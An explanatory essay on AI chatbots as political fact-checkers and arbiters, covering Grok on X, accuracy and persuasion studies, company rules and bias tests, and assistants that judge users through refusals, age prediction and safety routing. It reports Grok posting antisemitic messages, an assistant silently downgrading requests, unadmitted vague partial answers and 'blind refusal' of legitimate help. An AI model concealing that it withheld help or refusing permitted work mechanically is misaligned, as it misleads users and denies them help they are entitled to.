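| Can confirm that a post is true | Yes | No |

The last row makes a large difference. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. X never displays a note that confirms a post, although volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in this study. Professional fact-checkers seldom confirm anything either. Only 8% of verdicts were "true" in a dataset covering 39 organisations, presumably because fact-checkers look for falsehoods while Grok checks whatever people ask about. In about half of its clear verdicts, therefore, Grok accuses nobody, and the person who wrote the post may welcome the verdict.

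Americans seem to expect this. Wack and Warren had a polling firm ask 1,000 adults how often Grok answers that a claim is true, and the median answer was between 45% and 54%.

Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how the programme would have developed without it. After the launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short record to project from, and other things could have caused the fall. Bobek and colleagues found no sign that prompting Grok about a post affected whether the post got a helpful note. If Grok is replacing notes, people are getting faster verdicts, but hardly anyone except the person who asked sees them, whereas a note is visible to everyone who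 views the post.

### How often the chatbots are right

Tests of chatbots' accuracy have set them very different tasks, so their results vary widely.

The most realistic test uses posts that people had asked about. Renault and colleagues compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok available directly to developers did better than the public bot. A later version of the paper, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3%.

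The professionals often disagreed with each other, which makes those numbers look less bad for Grok. Many of the posts must have been hard to classify, perhaps because they mixed true and false claims or left out context. When experts disagree about a post, a chatbot that agrees with one of them hasn't clearly made a mistake, though it may still have sounded much surer than it should have.

The bots also often disagreed with each other. Renault and colleagues found that on posts both had rated, Grok and Perplexity agreed 52.6% of the time, and one called the post true and the other false 13.6% of the time. Most of the other disagreements were milder. Wack and Warren gave one of Perplexity's models a sample of posts on which Grok had reached a clear verdict. When the model could decide, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This agreement is only modest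 evidence of accuracy, because two chatbots can make the same mistake.

Deliberate propaganda is easier to fact-check in one respect, because someone has already established that the story is false. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers from NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six popular chatbots in July about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, though the AI summaries above some search results did worse.

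NPR counted muddled answers as failures. When asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI first presented the story as a French magazine's reporting and only expressed doubt in its sixth paragraph. Many readers would have stopped reading by then. The test included no true stories, so it didn't measure how often chatbots call true stories false, and a chatbot that denied everything would have got a perfect score. An earlier audit, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, found that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025. The 2026 result looks better, but the two tests used different questions and scoring.

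For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 civic questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave old figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a separate analysis, several models gave Full Fact misinformation about false claims then circulating online, even after it had published its own checks of those claims.

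Chatbots scored worst on the most exacting test. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims and asked them to match PolitiFact's exact rating of each, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Using only what they had learned in training, the models scored between 0.1 and 0.3 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and counts all six ratings equally. Random guessing would score about 0.17. Web search helped some models. Given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best model scored 0.90, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

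A model that chose "False" where PolitiFact had chosen "Pants on Fire" got no credit, so low scores here don't mean that chatbots can't tell true from false. The score of 0.90 doesn't show that they can investigate a claim either, because a summary of PolitiFact's article nearly gives the model the answer. The result suggests that chatbots depend heavily on someone else having checked the claim first, which is a problem for breaking news. Indicator thinks Grok may be right more often than not overall, but strongly advises against trusting a single answer from it on fast-moving stories or images of conflict.

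### What right and wrong verdicts do to belief

An early experiment found that chatbot fact-checks did not help people judge headlines. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which couldn't search the web. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled only three as true, four as false and 13 as uncertain.

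When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by 12.75 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, though this happened with only two headlines. Overall, ChatGPT's checks didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Checks by human fact-checkers widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true ones.

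Two years later, with a much better model, people benefited. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, report two experiments with 705 Americans in total. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. Both also had to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. The first experiment went like this:

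1. Each participant rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, from 1 to 5. Half were true, and half favoured each party.
2. They saw examples of the outlets that the first chatbot used, such as Fox News or The Guardian, but not a description of its politics.
3. They asked it at least one question about each of the first four headlines. It began its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and gave sources.
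4. They rated those headlines again.
5. They did the same with the other chatbot and the other four headlines.

In the second experiment, participants chose one chatbot and used it throughout. The average changes in trust were:

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, assigned / chosen chatbot | False headlines, assigned / chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 / +1.09 | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 / −1.02 | +0.45 / +0.27 |
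| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 / +0.19 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

A wrong verdict reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a correct one raised it. When the chatbot said a false headline was true, people resisted more but still moved towards its answer. Based on the first experiment's figures, a chatbot that always gave a definite verdict would have to be right about true headlines slightly more than half the time to avoid lowering trust in them on average.

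These chatbots easily passed that test, labelling between 80% and 91% of true headlines correctly. ChatGPT 3.5 had failed it, which largely explains why the older experiment found no benefit. He and colleagues also point out that their participants talked to a live chatbot, whereas those in the older experiment saw fixed text.

The size of these changes is uncertain. Nobody rated the headlines a second time without consulting a chatbot, so some people may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. The researchers also didn't choose at random which headlines the chatbot got wrong. It probably made its mistakes on unclear stories, where people had less reason to keep their first opinion.

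The most awkward verdict for designers of fact-checkers is "unverifiable." It is the honest response to an unsettled claim, but in both experiments it lowered trust in false headlines, and in the first it also lowered trust in true ones. In 2024, by contrast, expressions of uncertainty from ChatGPT had increased belief in false headlines. People may read an admission of uncertainty as a warning or as partial confirmation, depending on its wording.

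### When people know whose chatbot it is

He and colleagues expected a chatbot's politics to matter more than it did. Most participants could tell which way each chatbot leaned, yet both chatbots moved trust in the right direction among liberals and conservatives. The exception was true headlines that favoured the other side, which gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed to lean that way. This is sensible, because a liberal has less reason to believe news that flatters conservatives when a conservative chatbot rates it true than when a neutral one does.

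In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbot fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' reactions differed by party when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when it came from Perplexity or when Grok wasn't named.

The result is consistent with the idea that people's opinion of a chatbot's owner affects how they respond to its verdicts. Grok belongs to one of Elon Musk's companies, and nearly all Americans have an opinion of him. However, the experiment doesn't separate Musk's reputation from Grok's own, and Grok had a political reputation before most people had used it. The unnamed chatbots in the other study had clearly slanted sources but no famous owner, which may be why people discounted them so little.

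People may prefer AI fact-checkers when they distrust the alternatives more. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) showed invented posts to 1,450 Republicans. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. Some posts carried a fact-checking label from an AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes. AI labels reduced reactions, comments and reposts on the false posts the most. Labels from independent fact-checkers made no reliable difference, and the effect of Community Notes disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

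Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The effect was also small. Taken together, the labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5% without a label. Participants who scrolled past a false post may still have believed it. Still, in a 2020 study that Hegemann cites, AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. Attitudes seem to have changed since then, or the older labels were less convincing.

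Knowing that AI was involved doesn't generally seem to make people reject a fact-check. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still helped readers tell true from false when they knew AI had assisted.

### How asking a chatbot differs from seeing a label

Users have much more freedom with a chatbot's verdict than with a platform's label. They choose to ask for it, they can question it or try another chatbot, and the post stays up whatever the answer. Any of these differences could make a verdict easier to accept, and together they could plausibly explain why people who resent fact-checking labels might still ask Grok. This explanation is mostly inference, because the experiments seldom varied these differences one at a time.

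The 2024 experiment varied whether people had to ask. Some participants saw ChatGPT's checks automatically, and others saw one only if they clicked a button. Neither group became significantly better at judging headlines. People who clicked were about 29 points more likely than those who didn't to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. Asking probably didn't cause this. People may have clicked mainly on stories they already half believed, and DeVerna and colleagues warn that the comparison can't show cause and effect. Hegemann's AI labels changed people's behaviour even though nobody had asked for them.

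The effect of being able to question the answer is harder to assess, because everyone in the 2026 experiments could do so. Outside the laboratory, people don't seem to do it much. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to its links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Grok often gives its users little to check. In Wack and Warren's data, 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. But pressing further may help. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer.

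When people could choose their chatbot in He and colleagues' second experiment, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Trust changed by similar amounts whether or not people had chosen the chatbot, although the two experiments recruited different people. Both chatbots were usually correct, so choosing the one that leaned their way seldom got people a more favorable verdict. On X, choosing a chatbot could sometimes get them one, because Grok and Perplexity directly contradict each other on about one in seven of the posts they both rate. If choice makes chatbots more acceptable there, the reason may be outcome alignment rather than a fairer procedure, since people can keep asking until they get the answer they wanted.

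None of these studies tested whether leaving the post up affects people's acceptance of the verdict. They measured acceptance by changes in beliefs or behaviour, not by whether people thought Grok had the right to judge political claims. Researchers could show people the same verdict on the same post as a reply from Grok, as a label and as the reason for removing the post, then ask whether X should keep using the system. I suspect approval would fall most sharply when the post was removed, especially among people who disagreed with the verdict.

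Unlike the user who asks Grok for a verdict, the person who wrote the post didn't request one and can't choose which chatbot is tagged. He can argue with Grok in the thread, but people who saw its first answer may not come back to read the rest. A typical reply gets 44 views, so the harm to him is usually small. It would be much greater if X began using Grok's verdicts to decide how many people see his posts.

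## How AI companies tell assistants to answer political questions

People also ask chatbots political questions that no fact-checker could settle, such as whether voters should have to show photo ID. AI companies largely decide in advance, through written rules and training, which questions have a correct answer and which are matters of opinion. A user who gets a balanced survey of views on a question she thinks is settled may object as strongly as one who gets a "false" label.

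### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its GPT models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. Each rule has one of five levels of authority, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). No one can override a top-level rule by typing an instruction, but a model should set aside a bottom-level rule whenever the context clearly calls for it.

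Objectivity is a fairly strong default in OpenAI's Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't infer this preference from what they seem to want to hear. A man who has spent an hour praising the Conservatives should therefore get the same answer about nationalising the railways as his Labour-voting sister, unless he asks for a Conservative one. Without such a rule, a chatbot could win approval from both by agreeing with each.

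The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier sorts questions in some detail:

| Kind of question | OpenAI's example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is the Earth flat? | Answer from reliable evidence |
| Moral | Should euthanasia be legal? | Describe laws, norms and differing views without taking a stance |
| About fundamental human rights violations | Should slavery be legal? | State clearly that it is wrong |
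| Without a valid opposing view | Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | Say yes |

These examples are probably still a good guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the previous one, from August. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The flat Earth example has the same weakness, since few users will feel that OpenAI has taken sides against them.

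Treating euthanasia as an open question and slavery as a settled one is a moral judgment. Most people would make the same judgment, but someone who believes euthanasia is murder may see a neutral answer as a concession to the other side. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its approach might be controversial for this reason.

When an unsettled question has several significant views, the 2025 version tells the model to give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. These two criteria can conflict. A claim that half the public believes on almost no evidence deserves a lot of space based on its acceptance but very little based on the evidence.

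OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The rules describe the company's aims, so they are weak evidence of the answers users will get.

### Anthropic, xAI and Google

Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains that the company wants its model, Claude, to understand most situations well enough to work out the rules for itself. On politics, it compares Claude's role to that of a judge or civil servant, who serves people of every party. Claude should generally keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself when informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

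This covers unsettled questions more directly than OpenAI's table does. But the answer is harder for a user to predict, because it depends so much on whether Claude considers the evidence clear.

xAI, which makes Grok, began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. That July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective views in the media were biased. It withdrew the first instruction within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X. The instruction did require evidence, but it also told the model which kind of mistake its owner worried about most.

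In the same month, users noticed that Grok sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, then looked for its company's. The published prompt contained no instruction to do this, so anyone who relied on the prompt would have missed the behavior.

Google has described a simpler default for its Gemini app, which should offer several points of view on contested subjects and express a particular opinion only if the user asks for one. Google had been more cautious in 2024, when it made Gemini decline election questions altogether.

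### Two questions about voting

Suppose a user asks whether fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. The claim is contested, but courts, recounts and audits did not find enough fraud to have changed the result. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, the assistant should say no and explain why. xAI's demand for substantiated claims supports the same answer. A model that followed Google's default too literally might present the claim as one of several viewpoints.

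She then asks whether voters should have to show photo ID. This is partly a question of values, because people differ over how to weigh the security of an election against the risk of turning away eligible voters. In their rules, all four companies favour having assistants set out the arguments without choosing between them.

But the answer also depends on facts, such as how often people impersonate other voters and how many citizens have no photo ID. An assistant can make the requirement look pointless by opening with how rare impersonation is, or sensible by opening with the broad public support for photo ID. Both statements are true, and none of the rules specifies which should come first.

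Finally, she demands a single word, yes or no. Grok's July 2025 prompt allowed it to ignore such restrictions on subjective political questions. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 version, a user insists that the model pick a side, and the recommended response is to flip an imaginary coin. This shows that the model isn't offering an opinion, but Americans in the jury survey gave a coin flip the lowest legitimacy score.

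OpenAI's rules let the model write an essay in favour of photo ID for a user, as long as it isn't designed to manipulate a specific person or demographic group. The 2025 version of the rules would allow a speech for a general audience but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities.

### OpenAI's 500 questions

Companies have also tried to measure whether their models keep to these rules. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that works as follows:

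1. Researchers chose 100 topics from the main US parties' platforms and from cultural disputes, such as gender roles.
2. They wrote five questions on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. One charged question about the Mexican border spoke of "racist border militarization", and another said that the country was "being invaded".
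3. The model answered all 500 or so questions.
4. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), using instructions that the researchers had checked against model answers of their own.

The grader looked for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

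The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. They were less objective on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Even the researchers' reference answers scored above zero, so a low score is hard to interpret except by comparison with other models.

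OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% (one in 10,000) of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 50 of every 10,000 were political, one biased response would be 2% of those. So bias could be rare overall but fairly common in the conversations where people would mind it.

A weakness of the test is that an OpenAI model graded OpenAI models, including itself. If the grader had learned to treat one side's vocabulary as neutral, it would miss the same slant in the answers. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem when it compared the Spec with the preferences of more than 1,000 people. It had a reasoning model rank possible answers according to the Spec, and warned that the ranking would depend on the model used, because the Spec leaves so much open to interpretation.

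The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that OpenAI never defines bias and mostly tests how the model behaves in conversation. The first objection is a little harsh, because the five faults amount to a working definition. But they do concern the manner of an answer much more than its accuracy, so a calm, even-handed answer with a wrong unemployment figure could score very well.

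### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic released its own test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts according to AINews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*. Each pair asks for the same task from opposing sides, such as an essay defending the Democratic position on healthcare and one defending the Republican position. A grader model compares the two answers. If the first is three polished paragraphs and the second is a list of caveats, the pair fails, even if each answer would look acceptable by itself. The grader also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing arguments and whether they refuse the task.

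This design catches a model that argues one side better than the other. OpenAI's could miss that difference, because a grader with only one essay can't compare it with what the model would have written for the other side.

The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports even-handedness scores from Anthropic's test of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AINews describes Grok 4 as similar to Sonnet and puts GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4 lower. Anthropic's test ranked a competitor first, which is mildly reassuring. The differences at the top are too small to matter much to anyone choosing a chatbot, and companies have since replaced these models.

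Paired prompts are a good test for balance only when both sides deserve equal treatment. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election would look balanced, but half of its essays would be misleading. Someone must therefore first remove the pairs in which one side is factually wrong, and people disagree about which pairs those are.

Both tests also use the two American parties as their reference points. If both parties support a policy that many economists or most Europeans oppose, an answer midway between the parties' positions will leave out the objection. And if one party changes its position, the answer that counts as balanced changes too, even if the evidence has not.

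### The sources behind election answers

OpenAI left web search out of its test because separate systems find and select sources. That is a large omission for questions about elections, because the model can't have learned the latest news in training.

Analysts at NewsGuard, the company that rates news sources, examined these choices before the 2026 midterms. They published their audit in Politico on 25 September under the title *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*. "Pink slime" is a nickname for partisan sites that look like local newspapers. The analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving 12 such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the results:

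| Chatbot | Answers citing at least one partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

The chatbot cited at least one of the partisan sites in 48.2% of the 168 answers, but told the reader that a site was partisan in only one. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text.

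The names of two Alaska websites don't reveal their political ties, which could easily have misled readers. The Alaska Independent, whose website dates from May 2026, belongs to American Independent Media, which runs left-leaning sites. The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with Republicans. Readers could also confuse the Alaska Independent with the Juneau Independent, an unrelated local news site. An AI assistant that drew on either partisan site could describe the state's Senate race in neutral language and still rely on one campaign's preferred facts.

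Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. As with Gmail's spam filter, the gap doesn't prove a political preference, because the left-leaning networks had published much more during the period. The two shares add up to 48.2%, which suggests that hardly any answers cited sites from both sides, so readers seldom got a site from one side to check against a site from the other.

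The figures almost certainly overstate how often ordinary users meet these sites, because the analysts built their questions around the sites. The ranking of the chatbots is also shaky, because Claude and Gemini gave 24 answers each and differ by only two. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. None of these weaknesses explains the missing labels. When a chatbot names a source but not its owner, readers have to find out who owns it themselves, and most users don't click the links.

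The audit measured what chatbots cited but didn't measure what anyone believed afterwards. It does show that a company could follow every rule about neutral language while leaving the more important political choice, which sources to cite, to its search system.

### Whether users see a slant

The companies use software to test answers for bias, but voters may still see a slant in an answer that passes. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and judge which way the answers leaned.

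Participants thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Republicans thought it was stronger. People's tendency to see bias in anything that disagrees with them doesn't fully explain this, because Democrats should then have found the same answers neutral or slightly conservative.

The answers that people saw as slanted may still have been accurate. When the evidence favours a position that Democrats usually hold, an accurate answer will look left-leaning to everyone. Perceived slant therefore reflects both unfair treatment and unwelcome facts, and a company that eliminated it might have to make some answers less accurate.

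When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and participants saw less slant in them. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. So neutral wording can help, at least with the group that has the most reason to feel left out. But interest stated in a survey is weaker evidence than continued use. The instruction also changed both the content and the phrasing of the answers, so the study can't show that softer phrasing alone would have helped as much.

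People may also want a neutral assistant for everyone else and one friendlier to their own views for themselves. When He and colleagues let people choose between two slanted chatbots, most picked the one on their own side. Those participants had no neutral option, so their choices don't show whether they would have turned one down. Researchers could test this by adding a neutral chatbot and seeing which of the three people returned to a month later.

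### The order on "woke AI"

Governments have begun to define neutrality for AI companies. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that set two conditions for language models the federal government buys. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as one. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

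The first condition resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic already asked of their models. The second is odder because it requires neutrality but singles out one side's ideas, so it isn't neutral itself. An agency could read it narrowly, as a ban on secretly altering answers to promote any cause, or broadly, as a reason to avoid models that describe racial discrimination in terms the administration dislikes.

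Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 leaned towards the narrow reading. It told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to request documents such as a summary of the model's training and limits, its acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies could ask for more detail, including system prompts and the results of bias tests, but the guidance didn't set a score that a model had to reach. Another order that month directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

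These rules directly cover only what the government buys and which laws apply, but companies have good reason to make one model that suits every customer. OpenAI published its bias test less than three months after the July order. Anthropic publicised its 94% score while the administration was intensifying its campaign, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*. The Decoder argues that Anthropic was bringing Claude into line with political demands, citing training that rewarded answers respectful of "traditional values and institutions". The timing fits that account, but it would also fit if Anthropic already wanted conservative customers, and the company's test would have caught favouritism towards either party.

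Officials can also mistake an opinion for a fact. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots reportedly ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. He treated the ranking as a factual error that might have deceived consumers. But ranking presidents requires deciding how to weigh speeches, appointments and foreign policy, so under OpenAI's rules the better response would have been to set out each president's record and let the user rank them. Changing the order to satisfy Bailey would not have made the answer more objective.

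## Assistants that judge their own users

Rules on political answers deal with the question, but assistants and the companies that run them also judge the person asking. They may conclude that a user means harm, is under 18, is in distress, or should be reported to the police.

| Verdict | What follows | What she can do if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her request is harmful | The assistant refuses or gives only part of an answer | Explain herself, rephrase, or try another assistant |
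| She is under 18 | She gets a more restricted version | Prove her age to another company |
| The conversation is sensitive or emotional | A different model answers that message | Very little |
| She may hurt somebody | The company bans her and may contact the police | Appeal against the ban, but not the police report |

Much of the evidence on how users feel about these judgments comes from people annoyed enough to complain online. Their complaints can reveal a real fault, but we can't tell from them how many other users agree.

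### Refusals

An assistant usually refuses because the wording of a request suggests that the answer could help someone do harm. But a novelist and a poisoner might type the same words. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how much the motive and the form of the refusal each matter to users. They gave 480 Americans eight requests each, with a motive to imagine for each one. A request for classic jokes, for example, came either from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted jokes to turn against a group of people. Participants then rated one of five responses, which a language model had written in advance:

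| Response | What it does | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Gives everything the person asked for | Best |
| Partial answer | Gives general information and leaves out the details, without admitting it | Less than half the drop of a flat refusal |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | In between, with some credit for transparency |
| Redirection | Declines and offers safer information on a related subject | In between, slightly lower |
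| Flat refusal | "I can't answer that" | Worst |

In an earlier study, people also found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than ones that offered information or another direction. The study, by Wester and colleagues (2024), is cited in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying refusals.

The motive made almost no difference to the ratings. Whether the response matched participants' expectations mattered most, much as agreement with the outcome did in the Facebook experiment. People preferred a full answer even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, and they reacted worse to a refusal in that role than in an innocent one. User ratings are a poor guide to whether an assistant should refuse, because they leave out the people a refusal protects, such as the targets of the jokes. The participants were also playing roles and had no real need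 for the answers.

Partial answers may have done well because they looked least like refusals. Zheng and colleagues defined them as deliberately vague answers with no sign of a refusal. Outside an experiment, someone who gets a vague reply about mixing two medicines may conclude that nothing more is known. The experiment didn't test answers that give the same general information but admit to leaving something out. Redirection was the closest to this, and it scored lower than partial answers.

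People may also feel differently once they discover that an assistant has been holding back. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic faced a backlash in June 2026 for silently downgrading some requests to its Claude Fable 5 model. The company changed course but said it would still downgrade some requests, partly because its terms forbid using the model to build competing AI systems and partly for national security. It said this didn't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. The backlash suggests that ratings collected before people know about the concealment may be too favourable, though it doesn't show what most customers thought.

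A user can challenge a refusal by explaining why she wants the answer. When Zheng and colleagues added motives to requests that looked harmless, the nine language models they tested often complied if the motive was innocent and withheld help if it was malicious. Explaining a motive is a quick form of appeal, but users can lie, as when someone planning a poisoning claims to be writing a novel. The appeal may also fail when an assistant applies a rule mechanically. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites research by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get round a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd.

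### Age prediction in ChatGPT

In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out software that predicts which ChatGPT users are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, a model bases the prediction on behaviour and account details, and users who give their age as under 18 when they sign up get extra protections automatically. This restricted version of ChatGPT became "ChatGPT for Teens" in August, when OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

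The software's judgment of a user's age has since come to matter more. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the software now keeps checking new signals, so it can move an account to the teen version after months in the adult one. In October OpenAI also announced that teenagers would no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing in the chat suggested violence. An adult locksmith the software mistakes for a 16-year-old could therefore lose answers he needs for work.

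He can correct the mistake only through Persona, an outside company that may ask for an official ID or a video selfie. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Where the option is available, an adult can also verify his age in advance, after which OpenAI stops predicting it.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who objected strongly, less to the extra click than to having to hand over personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age. A bank customer can usually clear up a declined payment by replying to a text, but an adult mistaken for a minor has to give up some privacy to correct the error.

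The argument for predicting users' ages is that the alternatives are worse. If OpenAI accepted whatever birthday people entered, a 13-year-old could get the adult version by giving 1990 as a birth year. If it required ID from everyone, every adult would lose the privacy that only misclassified adults lose now. Complaints also come mainly from misclassified adults, because a 15-year-old whom the software takes for an adult has no reason to report the error.

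The number of complaints can't show how accurate age-prediction software is. If it misjudged only 1% of 100 million adults, a million people would have grounds to complain. OpenAI has promised a regular safety report but hasn't committed to including error rates for age prediction (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

Polls show support for age limits. When Leger (2026) asked 1,848 Canadians how old people should have to be to use AI chatbots independently, more than 60% chose 16 or older, and about one in 20 wanted no limit. But respondents could want a limit without wanting software to infer their age from their chats.

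### Routing emotional conversations to another model

The dispute over distress began with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. It was unusually agreeable, which made some users devoted to it and also fuelled cases in which users became delusional, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, a September 2025 TechCrunch article. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, many users demanded GPT-4o back.

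In September, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing a safety router (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). If a message touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router could send it to GPT-5 or a reasoning model that would handle it with more care. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active only if they asked.

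The Decoder noted that OpenAI had earlier described the router as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Turley's wording covered far more. A woman describing her father's funeral is discussing an emotional topic, but she may be coping well and just want to talk about him.

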